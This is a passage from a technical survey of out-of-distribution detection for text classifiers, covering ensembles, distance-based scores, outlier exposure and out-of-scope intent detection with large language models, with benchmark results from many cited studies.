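Suppose the word "striker" appears almost exclusively in the sport articles of a newspaper training set. Every classifier in an ensemble trained on that set can reduce its training loss by relying on the word, whatever its random seed. They may then all label a health article about a striker's knee as sport with high confidence. Another classifier trained on the same articles would probably do the same.

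Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model also share most of what they learned about language. Changing the random seed doesn't change the pretrained features or the labels. Dropout and Bayesian adapters often produce members that are even more similar, since they vary a single fine-tuned classifier.

The normal model from the section on AUROC gives a rough idea of what this costs. Suppose that one classifier's OOD score has an AUROC of 75%, and that a share $\rho$ of the score's variance within each group comes from features that all the classifiers treat alike. The rest is independent between classifiers. Averaging the scores of $M$ classifiers leaves the gap between the groups unchanged and multiplies the variance by

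$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}.$$

| Shared variance $\rho$ | AUROC, one classifier | AUROC, five classifiers | AUROC, unlimited classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 81% | 83% |
| 90% | 75% | 76% | 76% |

This simplifies the real procedure, which averages probabilities before computing entropy. But it shows why a larger ensemble may hardly help, since averaging removes the errors that differ between classifiers but not the ones they share.

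Li and colleagues object more fundamentally that Bayesian methods and ensembles don't fix the mismatch between label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty. Training more classifiers to tell cars from trucks doesn't require any of them to learn the features that distinguish either from a dog. For the same reason, they doubt that epistemic uncertainty, which would vanish with unlimited ID data, is the right thing to measure.

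One reply is that real training sets are limited, so classifiers disagree in regions where the data doesn't determine the prediction, and that disagreement can be useful. Lafage and colleagues' three heads raised AUROC by 4.6 points on text, and a detector can be useful without measuring OOD uncertainty perfectly. But this reply is weakest for inputs close to the training data. Hofman and colleagues' ensemble gained little on near images, and the Imperial thesis found that a different kind of averaging gave little improvement on the closest questions.

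Shared shortcuts plausibly explain those small gains, but these experiments didn't measure how often separate classifiers make the same confident mistakes on near-OOD text. An engineer can check this by training only two or three classifiers with different seeds and collecting the held-back texts that the first one labels confidently. If the others confidently choose the same labels, more seeds are unlikely to help. Classifiers based on different pretrained models may disagree more, although they would still learn from the same labelled examples.

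### The cost in forward passes

An ensemble of $M$ complete classifiers needs $M$ training runs, storage for $M$ models and $M$ forward passes (runs of an input through a network) per text. Dropout needs only one stored model, but ten predictions still take ten passes. Bayesian adapters usually need one pass for each set of weights drawn from the posterior.

Lafage and colleagues measured the computation these methods need on a time-series classifier. For one dataset, a single network used 3.7 billion operations, compared with 14.8 billion for four networks, 37.1 billion for ten dropout passes and 59.3 billion for 16 draws from a Bayesian network. The number of operations grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of predictions averaged.

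Some designs avoid most of this extra computation. Three heads on a shared BERT need only one pass through BERT itself. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues approximate the effect of the adapter's uncertainty with a normal distribution over the logits and sample from it, which takes no further passes, though they still have to calculate how the logits change with the adapter's weights. The best router in the Imperial thesis added about 1% to the model's computation.

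Storage also matters. With $r=8$, Dubovik and colleagues' ordinary adapter had about 0.8 million trainable parameters. Its Bayesian version used 9.4 million numbers to describe the posterior, while their small Bayesian adapter needed only 74,000.

Another way to save computation is to run the extra passes only when the first prediction has high entropy. That would suit a system meant to find ambiguous texts, but it would skip near-OOD texts that the first classifier labels confidently, even when a second classifier would have disagreed.

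## Using features, likelihoods and outlier examples

A detector that averages several classifiers still relies on label probabilities. Other methods use the feature vector, which can contain information that the output layer discards. Others train the classifier on examples of out-of-distribution text to make its entropy more useful. These methods can help a lot, but those that work well for an unseen class often work poorly for a new domain, and vice versa.

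### Nearest-neighbour distance

KNN (k nearest neighbours) makes the fewest assumptions about the training data. Before deployment, an engineer runs every training text through the network, divides each feature vector by its length and stores the result. For a new text with feature vector $h$, the system computes $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$, finds the $k$-th closest stored vector $z_{(k)}$ and uses the distance to it as the OOD score:

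$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

KNN needs no labels, but it has to store a feature vector for each training example. For Baran and colleagues' 66,223 training headlines, with 768 features each from RoBERTa-base, the vectors take up about 200 megabytes. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

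In an invented example, each feature vector has only two numbers. Dividing a vector by its length leaves only its direction, and two vectors scaled this way are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart if the angle between them is $\theta$. The vectors for three sport articles are at 0°, 6° and 12°, and those for three politics articles are at 90°, 96° and 102°. The vector for a new match report is at 8°, and the one for an article from an unseen health section is at 30°.

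| $k$ | Score of match report | Score of health article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.00 |

The health article is much closer to sport than to politics, so a classifier might confidently label it sport. KNN still gives it the higher score when $k$ is 1 or 3. There are only three sport articles, so at $k=4$ both scores measure the distance to a politics article, and the order reverses. Uppaal and colleagues saw the same effect with 20 Newsgroups. Detection was best at $k=1$ and stayed strong until $k$ reached the size of a training class, about 400 to 600 posts.

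### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored texts with a summary of them. The engineer computes the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around their class means. The score is the distance to the closest class:

$$\text{MD}_k(h) = (h-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k), \qquad s(x) = \min_k \text{MD}_k(h).$$

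This takes little compute, but it requires labels and enough texts to estimate $\Sigma$, which has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 features. The sign also needs checking, because Zhou and colleagues put a minus in front of the minimum while defining high scores as OOD, and Uppaal and colleagues omit the minus while defining high scores as ID.

The Mahalanobis method assumes that the feature vectors in each class are normally distributed with the same spread. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that in many image networks, the lengths of these vectors vary too much for this to hold. Dividing each vector by its length, as KNN does, improved detection across 44 models.

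Near-OOD inputs expose another weakness. Along the directions in which the features vary independently (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$), the distance to a class is

$$\text{MD}(h) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d},$$

where $l_d$ is the text's displacement from the class mean in direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance there. If the assumption of normality holds, every direction contributes 1 on average for an ID text, whether or not it helps detection. With 768 directions, the sum has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39. Suppose an unseen class differs from the closest training class in just one direction, by five standard deviations. That adds only 25 to the average distance, so AUROC is about 67%. The one useful direction would give more than 99.9% by itself.

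### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed this problem in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two sets of photographs, but the remaining directions contributed so much to the sum that AUROC was only 75%. Their remedy is to fit one more normal distribution to all the training data, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

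$$\text{RMD}_k(h) = \text{MD}_k(h) - \text{MD}_0(h).$$

The smallest $\text{RMD}_k$ is the OOD score. In directions where the classes have the same mean, the two distances nearly cancel. AUROC rose to 81%, but the method requires one more mean and covariance matrix.

The Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the logarithm of a normal density, plus a constant, so the relative version is a likelihood ratio. It measures whether a class-specific model fits the text better than a general one. Zhang applies a similar idea to words by comparing a fine-tuned language model with the original.

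When BERT had not been fine-tuned, the relative distance raised AUROC on unsupported assistant requests from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning, it reached 97.6%, slightly below the plain distance at 97.9% and above MSP at 97.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the unhelpful features.

The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. If a text from a new domain is unusual only in directions that don't separate the known classes, the two distances cancel, however unusual the text is. Ren and colleagues designed and tested the method for near-OOD inputs, so their results don't show that it can detect a change of domain within a task.

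### ViM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) developed virtual-logit matching (ViM) because some OOD images are easy to detect from the features but hard to detect from the logits, while for others the reverse is true.

*In or Out?* (2023) sets out the calculation. The engineer finds the directions in which the training features vary most, after shifting the origin to account for the output layer's bias terms. Together these directions form the principal space. The part of a new feature vector outside that space is its residual $r$, and a large residual means that the text has an unusual combination of features. ViM turns the residual's length into an extra logit, $z_0 = \alpha\lVert r\rVert$. The constant $\alpha$ is chosen so that $z_0$ equals the largest ordinary logit on average over the training data. The OOD score is the softmax probability of the extra logit:

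$$p_0 = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_0+E(x))}}.$$

The second form shows that ViM ranks texts by the scaled residual plus the energy $E(x)$. The match report and knee-injury article from the earlier score comparison had energies of −6.01 and −5.02. If their scaled residuals were 6 and 8, their ViM scores would be 0.50 and 0.95.

ViM doesn't require OOD examples, but the user has to choose the size of the principal space. On the news benchmark, it was among the best methods for detecting held-back headlines but did poorly on long reviews.

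### Whether to fine-tune at all

Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning RoBERTa made KNN worse at detecting a new domain but better at detecting unseen news classes. Their full results, mostly from single runs, also cover the Mahalanobis distance and a distant task.

| Training data | OOD texts | MSP | KNN, fine-tuned | KNN, untuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
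| 20 Newsgroups | RTE sentence pairs | 83.3% | 92.2% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 78.1% | 86.5% | 96.7% | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| HuffPost news | Held-back news classes | 84.4% | 92.5% | 81.6% | 87.7% | 55.0% |

With 20 Newsgroups as the training data, the untuned model had an AUROC of 100.0% on six of seven OOD sources and about 99% on the seventh, IMDB. Differences in length may have helped, since most of the other six sources contain much shorter texts than newsgroup posts, while IMDB reviews are similar in length.

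Without fine-tuning, though, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance at detecting unseen news classes, because the feature vectors for the whole news domain formed one narrow cluster. The centres of different classes were only about 3 degrees apart on average. Headlines from an unseen class fell inside this cluster, while text from other domains fell outside it. After one pass through the training data, the class centres were nearly 90 degrees apart, with gaps between them where unseen classes could stand out. But fine-tuning also drew text from other domains towards the class clusters, making it harder to detect.

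Stopping training early is a possible compromise. For the classifier trained on IMDB, one pass gave 93.8% accuracy and a Mahalanobis AUROC of 95.1% on SST-2. Nine more passes added 0.1 points of accuracy and lowered the AUROC by nearly six points. Stopping early on the news classes would lose much more accuracy, which rose from 74.5% to 89.0% over the same period, while KNN's AUROC hardly changed.

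Training only the output layer preserves the original features, but Uppaal and colleagues found that it classified newsgroup posts poorly, with 61% accuracy after 100 passes over the training data. Full fine-tuning reached 86% after ten passes. A system that needs both accurate labels and strong detection of new domains can keep an untuned copy of the model alongside the classifier. This adds no training, but each text needs a second forward pass.

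### Contrastive fine-tuning

Before Uppaal and colleagues questioned the need for fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues had tried to improve it. Their contrastive loss treats texts from different training classes as stand-ins for OOD text. It adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}.$$

In their preferred version, each pair of texts from the same class adds $\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$ to the contrastive term, which pulls the two together. Each pair from different classes adds $\max(0,\ \xi-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2)$, which pushes them apart until their squared distance reaches the margin $\xi$. The margin is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the current training batch, so it needs no tuning on OOD data. After training, the OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance.

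Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect detection on their cross-task tests. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests with 20 Newsgroups, however, the method did only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis AUROC, averaged over the seven OOD sources, was 97.0% with Zhou and colleagues' method, 96.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 99.9% with no fine-tuning.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested a more standard contrastive loss based on the angles between feature vectors. On held-back news classes, KNN's AUROC was within 0.1 points of the result with ordinary fine-tuning. On SST-2, with IMDB as the training data, it was lower, at 83.8%. After ten passes through the training data, the two sentiment classes pointed in almost opposite directions, and reviews were about 4 degrees from their class centre on average. Clusters this tight suit the training task but leave little room for features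 that distinguish one source of reviews from another.

### Training with outlier examples

Outlier exposure, introduced by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changes the classifier so that entropy works better. During training, the classifier sees ordinary labelled texts and a separate collection of outliers. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right].$$

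The first term falls as the probability of the correct label $y$ rises. The second is smallest when an outlier's probabilities are all equal, which is also when its entropy is highest. With three classes, the second term's minimum is 1.10. An outlier with the knee-injury article's logits of 5, 1 and 0 would contribute 3.02, so training would make its probabilities more equal. The method requires retraining and a suitable set of outliers, but adds no computation when the classifier is in use.

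Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with outlier examples significantly improved detection on text and images, including kinds of outlier not seen in training. Li and colleagues, who are less optimistic, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with outliers from a larger photograph collection. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The classifier also became less accurate on its own test images, and its accuracy on images of known classes from other sources or with added distortions fell by more than 10%. A text classifier trained this way might become worse at labelling reviews from a new domain.

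Another approach is to give outliers their own class. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD class. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. The network learns to use features that separate those particular outliers from the training data. Learning to flag recipes by words like "simmer", for example, doesn't help a classifier flag an article about a footballer's surgery.

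### Outliers written by a language model

Collecting outliers close to the training data is difficult, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses outliers written by a language model, Llama 3 70B. A smaller Llama 2 model was trained to separate two ID classes from a third, OOD class. The evaluation covered nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets. On the four far pairs, which used maths and programming problems as OOD text, AUROC was at least 99.99%. On a further pair, which separated chat from maths and code in a reward model's data, detection accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 95.2% when training on real outliers.

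The table gives AUROC for the other four pairs, which Abbas and colleagues call "near". "Best score" is the highest AUROC among MSP, energy, ReAct and DICE, with no outliers used in training. "Real outliers" come from the same dataset as the OOD test texts.

| Training data | OOD texts | Best score | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on news sites, toxic or not | Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.3% | 97.7% | 99.99% |
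| Comments on news sites, toxic or not | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 68.7% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour, harmful or not | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 72.0% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour, harmful or not | Discrimination and hate speech | 59.0% | 74.4% | 86.4% |

The gains are large, but the prompts described each target. One asked for film reviews, and the one for ToxiGen asked for implicitly toxic text about minority groups. The experiment shows that generated examples can replace collected ones when developers know what kind of text to expect. It is much weaker evidence that this works for near-OOD text nobody has anticipated.

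The two highest results also come from new sources, while the last two rows involve new categories from the same source as the training data. In the last row, even a model trained on real outliers missed half of the OOD texts when it accepted 95% of the ID ones, which suggests that the categories overlap.

Adding an OOD class can reduce accuracy on the original task, which fell from 83.5% to 68.9% on the pair involving sexual content, drugs and weapons. A separate detector avoids this drop, and it performed about as well as the three-class model on the news-site comments.

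### Attention-based pooling of token features

All the distances above reduce a text to one feature vector, which can hide an unusual combination of words. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Every ID text has tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average is about (0, 0) in both cases, so no distance between averages can separate them.

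AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If the columns of $Z$ are the token vectors and $w$ is a learned query vector, the pooled vector is

$$\bar z = Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top}w).$$

Tokens that align with $w$ get more weight, and $\beta$ controls how much more. With $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the product $w^{\top}\bar z$ is 1.93 for the ID text and 0 for the OOD text. The method learns many such queries from ID texts while the language model stays fixed. For each query, it compares the text's value of $w^{\top}\bar z$ with the value for the whole training set, and the OOD score depends on the sum of the squared differences. With $\beta=0$ and as many queries as features, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Scoring a text takes longer than computing its Mahalanobis distance but much less time than a forward pass through the encoder.

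Hofmann and colleagues tested a model that summarises BBC articles. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a change of publisher within the same task, AUROC was 69.0% with the Mahalanobis distance on averaged features and 97.5% with AP-OOD. On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD raised the average AUROC over eight OOD sources only from 71.0% to 74.8%.

Neither task is text classification. The gain also may not carry over to unseen classes, where Chen and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens and layers hardly helped. Attention-based pooling could do better, but that still needs testing.

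### The useful directions depend on the OOD text

Li and colleagues took features from four ImageNet classifiers and used actual OOD images to choose a small set of directions for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for detecting new ImageNet classes made the same distance worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals, a problem that a better distance formula may not solve.

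In practice, a detector's directions have to be chosen without the OOD data. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM try to find them using only the training data. For the vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested, the two methods were little better than the plain Mahalanobis distance at detecting new classes, and sometimes worse. Adding the Mahalanobis and MSP scores together didn't reliably improve detection either.

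A more accurate model of the training data isn't a general solution. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring each value by its true ID density gives 2 and −2 the same score, and AUROC is 86%. Ranking the values from low to high raises AUROC to 92%, but choosing that ranking requires knowing that OOD values tend to be higher.

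The experiments on feature directions used images, but the results for untuned and fine-tuned RoBERTa fit the same pattern, since the features that worked best for new domains did worse on unseen news classes. Engineers who know what kind of change is likely can test both features and scores on held-back classes or on a second source they already have. The table shows which signals suit each case, based mainly on the text experiments.

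| Signal | Unseen classes, same source | New domain, same task | Distant task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or MSP | Weak on similar news classes, better on distinct ones | Often weak | Usually good, with exceptions |
| KNN on fine-tuned features | Best first choice | Moderate to good | Good |
| KNN or Mahalanobis on untuned features | Weak on news classes | Very good on IMDB against SST-2 | Near-perfect in most tests |
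| Relative Mahalanobis | Helps with untuned features, little gain after fine-tuning | May cancel the evidence | Not its purpose |
| Perplexity | Weak | Good for most sentiment and inference pairs, poor for toxic comments | Depends on how predictable the text is |
| Training with outliers | Helps if the outliers resemble the new classes | Can detect an anticipated domain but may reduce accuracy there | Near-perfect when the prompts described the task |

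## Unsupported requests in assistants, and classification by large language models

Intent detection means matching a customer's message to one of the actions an assistant can perform. A banking assistant might recognise requests to check a balance, make a transfer or block a card. If a customer asks to add a second person to the account and the assistant can't do that, an ordinary classifier will still choose one of the supported actions. The message is near-OOD because it belongs to a new class, and developers of assistants usually call it out-of-scope.

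### CLINC150 and its successors

Much of the research uses CLINC150, a dataset described in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019). Paid crowd workers wrote 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. The dataset also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Some were failed attempts to write a request for a known intent, and others were responses to prompts about topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the responses to these prompts were out of scope, so people who knew the 150 intents had to check them.

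BERT classified 96.2% of the supported requests correctly, but a threshold on its top probability caught only 52.3% of the unsupported ones. When a 151st class for unsupported requests replaced the threshold, BERT caught 40.3% of them after training on 100 examples of that class and 59.2% after 250.

The choice of threshold probably explains much of this weakness. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on validation data with 3,000 supported requests and only 100 unsupported ones, so avoiding false alarms affected the score far more than catching unsupported requests. MSP separates the two groups well, with an AUROC of 95.7% for Chen and colleagues' RoBERTa.

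The unsupported requests in CLINC150 can be about almost anything. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) argued that evaluations also need requests that belong to a supported domain but match no supported intent, such as a request to add a person to the account. It introduced two datasets for this case and found that pretrained transformers did poorly on both same-domain and general out-of-scope requests.

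### Classes that exist only in a prompt

A large language model can detect intents without training on labelled requests. The developer lists the actions in a prompt, adds the customer's message and asks the model to choose one. This changes what "in-distribution" means, because the model's own training data probably includes many conversations about joint bank accounts, for example. A request for one is out-of-distribution only in the sense that no option in the prompt is correct.

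*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) expresses this as a formula. If $x$ is the message, $C$ the set of options and $Y$ the correct label, then

$$G(x,C) = \mathbf{1}\{Y \in C\},$$

which is 1 if the correct label is among the options and 0 otherwise. A detector has to recognise when $G$ is 0. Editing the list can change $G$ even though the message and the model stay the same.

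In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) divided CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps, with 75 each. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the first app, classified 96.8% of its requests correctly but 0% of the second app's, because it had no outputs for those labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received only the relevant list of labels and classified 94.3% of the first app's requests and 93.9% of the second's correctly. The second app's requests are all OOD for RoBERTa but are ordinary requests for Claude once the prompt lists their intents.

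A familiar class in a new domain has no clear counterpart when a large language model classifies text from a prompt. If the prompt asks only whether a review is positive or negative, film reviews and restaurant reviews are equally in scope. Researchers also can't assume that a held-back class is new to the model, because the model's pretraining data may include the benchmark.

### Getting a signal from the model

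The simplest signal is an extra option such as "none of these", and the system flags the message if the model chooses it. This produces a yes-or-no decision, so there is no threshold to adjust unless the software can read the option's probability.

The wording of the options can affect detection. The same benchmark tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, alongside Laya and Jev, which choose among options supplied with each request. Describing the "none" option in terms of the task raised Laya's detection of missing emotion labels by 25 points but didn't change the other two models' detection. Replacing the options' names with neutral codes lowered Qwen's detection by 20 points on news topics and 31 on encyclopedia entries. These tests used at most 20 texts per task, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

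Another signal is entropy over the label tokens. The prompt assigns a letter to each option. The software reads the probability of each letter as the model's next token, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. Rescaled values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90 nats. But the rescaled values would be the same if the original probabilities were only 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 because the model was much more likely to begin with "Sorry". The multiple-choice experiment in Li's thesis avoided losing this information by computing entropy over the whole vocabulary.

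If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the developer can ask the same question several times and compute the entropy of the answers. When each label is a single token and the temperature is 1, the answer frequencies estimate the same probabilities, but this requires more calls to the model. A lower temperature hides uncertainty. At 0.2, the probabilities above become 0.97, 0.03 and 0.0001, and the entropy falls to 0.14.

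Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, used a temperature of 0.2 in their main experiments. One model's repeated answers agreed almost completely on 77% of the cases in a symptom dataset, but only 60% of those answers were correct. Agreement was therefore a poor guide to mistakes on in-distribution texts, which makes it a doubtful way to detect out-of-distribution ones.

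Developers who run a model themselves can also use its internal representations. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a frozen Llama 2 model on BANKING77, a dataset of banking requests, with 38 supported and 39 unsupported intents. MSP had an AUROC of 46.8% and energy 41.8%, both worse than chance. On two tests with CLINC150's travel and banking requests, MSP reached 89% and 91%. The model's output therefore helped separate two subjects but not intents within one subject. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise reports that near-OOD text is substantially harder than far-OOD text for systems that restrict a language model to one domain.

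A linear classifier on one of the Llama model's hidden layers reached 95.8% on BANKING77, so the network contained the information needed to distinguish supported from unsupported requests. However, *SCOPE* trained that classifier on examples of both. The Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require unsupported examples, reached only 67.1%.

### Removing the correct option

The 2026 benchmark also used CLINC150 to compare same-domain requests with general ones. In one test, the prompt listed the five incorrect intents that best matched the words of a supported request, plus "none". In the other, it listed the five intents that best matched a general out-of-scope request from CLINC150.

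| Model | Correct intent removed: detected | General request: detected | Supported requests wrongly rejected in the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 86.0% | 92.0% | 27.7%, 30.4% |
| Jev | 63.7% | 77.0% | 3.3%, 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 67.0% | 3.7%, 2.8% |

All three models did worse when the correct intent was missing. Laya's difference could be due to chance, since there were only 100 general requests, but Jev's and Qwen's differences are too large for that. In some of the apparent misses, the next-best intent may be a reasonable answer, because CLINC150's intents can overlap.

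Longer lists of intents also made two of the models worse at rejecting general requests. As the lists grew from two intents to ten, Qwen's detection rate fell from 85% to 63% and Jev's from 84% to 75%. Laya's rose from 83% to 99%, but Laya wrongly rejected nearly half of the supported requests whose correct intent was on the list.

Rodrigues and Vas also compared Claude with RoBERTa, fine-tuned with an out-of-scope class, on CLINC150's general requests. Claude caught 85.6% of the unsupported requests and RoBERTa caught 58.1%. But judging by their F1 scores (85.0% and 73.0%), Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests, while RoBERTa rejected only about 11. Adjusting RoBERTa's threshold to allow as many false alarms as Claude might close much of the gap in detection. Claude also took about 400 times as long per request.

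### GPT-4o on held-back intents

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) focused on near-OOD requests. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three public datasets and three from companies in banking, insurance and telecommunications. They held back half of the intents in each dataset as OOD.

They compared ten methods. The baseline was a small classifier with a frozen encoder, which flagged a request if no intent had a probability of at least 0.9. Six methods gave GPT-4o a list of intents and a "fallback" option. These differed in the number of example requests per intent (0, 10 or 45) and in whether the list contained every known intent or only the five most similar to the request.

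The other three methods were hybrids. The small classifier proposed an intent, and GPT-4o read examples and judged only whether that intent fitted. The contrastive version also included examples of the classifier's second and third choices. The table shows F1 for the held-back requests.

| Dataset | Small classifier | GPT-4o, names only | GPT-4o, 10 examples per intent | Contrastive hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
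| BANKING77 | 61.1% | 71.6% | 68.9% | 80.2% |
| CLINC150 | 70.4% | 84.5% | 90.6% | 95.7% |
| DSTC Finance | 84.2% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| Company data, banking | 79.1% | 77.5% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Company data, insurance | 79.4% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 88.5% |
| Company data, telecommunications | 79.1% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 88.3% |

BANKING77 was the hardest dataset for every method in the table. Its intents all come from one domain, whereas CLINC150's come from ten, so BANKING77's held-back requests are likely to resemble known ones more closely. Sali and Toraman attribute the difficulty to mislabelled and overlapping examples, and the two explanations could both be true.

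Methods that caught more unsupported requests sometimes did worse on supported ones. On BANKING77, GPT-4o with only the intent names caught 66.0% of the held-back requests, compared with 42.5% for the small classifier, but its F1 on supported requests was 77.2%, compared with the classifier's 92.7%. With ten examples per intent, GPT-4o's F1 rose to 90.6%, but it caught fewer of the held-back requests (54.9%).

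The hybrids offered a better trade-off. With a neutral prompt, one hybrid caught 62.7% of the held-back requests and had an F1 of 93.0% on supported ones. A more sceptical prompt raised the share caught to 84.0% but lowered the F1 to 89.7%. Rewording the prompt can therefore shift the balance between the two, as changing a threshold does, but a developer can't predict by how much.

The comparison probably makes GPT-4o look better than it should, because the small classifier used a simple confidence score with the same threshold on every dataset. Sali and Toraman didn't test KNN on a fine-tuned encoder, which worked much better on unseen classes in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

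They then measured the effect of adding known intents. On CLINC150, they kept the same 38 held-back intents and gave GPT-4o 37, 74 or 112 known intents.

| Method | Held-back requests caught with 37 known intents | 74 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, names only | 87.4% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 91.0% | 86.8% | 78.1% |
| Contrastive hybrid | 96.8% | 95.7% | 94.0% |

A longer list may be harder for the model to use. But adding intents also makes it more likely that one of them resembles a held-back request, which would make detection harder even if list length didn't matter. The hybrid's smaller decline suggests that list length contributes, since its prompt includes only a few intents at a time.

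Earlier models were more sensitive to this. In *Beyond the Known* (2024), Sali and Toraman report that GPT-3.5 lost about 50 points of F1 on OOD requests as the number of known intents rose from 5 to 40. They also found that weaker models benefited most from the hybrid. On CLINC150, Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 54.8% of the held-back requests when given only the intent names, and 96.5% in the hybrid with a neutral prompt. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of all these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what the newer ones can do.

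### Which requests reach the large model

The hybrid sends every request to GPT-4o. To save money, Sali and Toraman suggest sending only those on which the small classifier has low confidence. As with extra ensemble passes, this would skip the near-OOD requests that the small classifier labels with high confidence.

In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) tested such a system on conversations among three or more people. They fine-tuned BERT five times with ten examples per intent and forwarded an utterance to the large language model if the five sets of probabilities varied too much. To shorten the prompt, they listed only the intents to which BERT gave the highest probabilities, stopping when the combined probability reached 85%.

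| Method | Out-of-scope F1, hospital robot | Out-of-scope F1, television dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 40.7% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B alone | 35.9% | 35.1% |
| BERT, then DeepSeek with all intents | 33.3% | 28.5% |
| BERT, then DeepSeek with a shortened list | 45.0% | 29.5% |

The shortened list helped on both datasets, but on the television dialogue BERT alone had the highest F1. That score is misleading. BERT classified only 10.5% of the supported utterances correctly, apparently because it rejected most of them. With Llama 3 70B in place of DeepSeek, forwarding hospital utterances with all the intents listed gave an out-of-scope F1 of zero, even though the prompt defined an out-of-scope label.

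Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, avoid the large model altogether. They combine two frozen sentence encoders with a small classifier that has an extra out-of-scope class. Its training outliers include questions from an unrelated dataset and artificial feature vectors that mix two known intents:

$$h^{\text{OOS}} = \theta h_{\beta} + (1-\theta)h_{\alpha},$$

where $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ represent requests from different intents and $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. After training, the system flags a request if no known intent's probability reaches a threshold, which they set using only supported requests.

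Their paper reports F1 gains of 8% to 20% over recent methods on out-of-scope requests. But the test sets combined held-back intents with CLINC150's 1,200 general requests, so the gains don't measure improvement on near-OOD requests alone. The artificial vectors lie between known intents, where entropy is often high already, so they may help less with a new intent that is close to one known intent and far from the others.

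### Entropy on unfamiliar symptoms

In their clinical study, Sharma and colleagues measured entropy directly. One dataset had six diagnoses, including asthma, arthritis and dengue. The OOD texts were plausible complaints outside those diagnoses, such as migraine and stomach problems.

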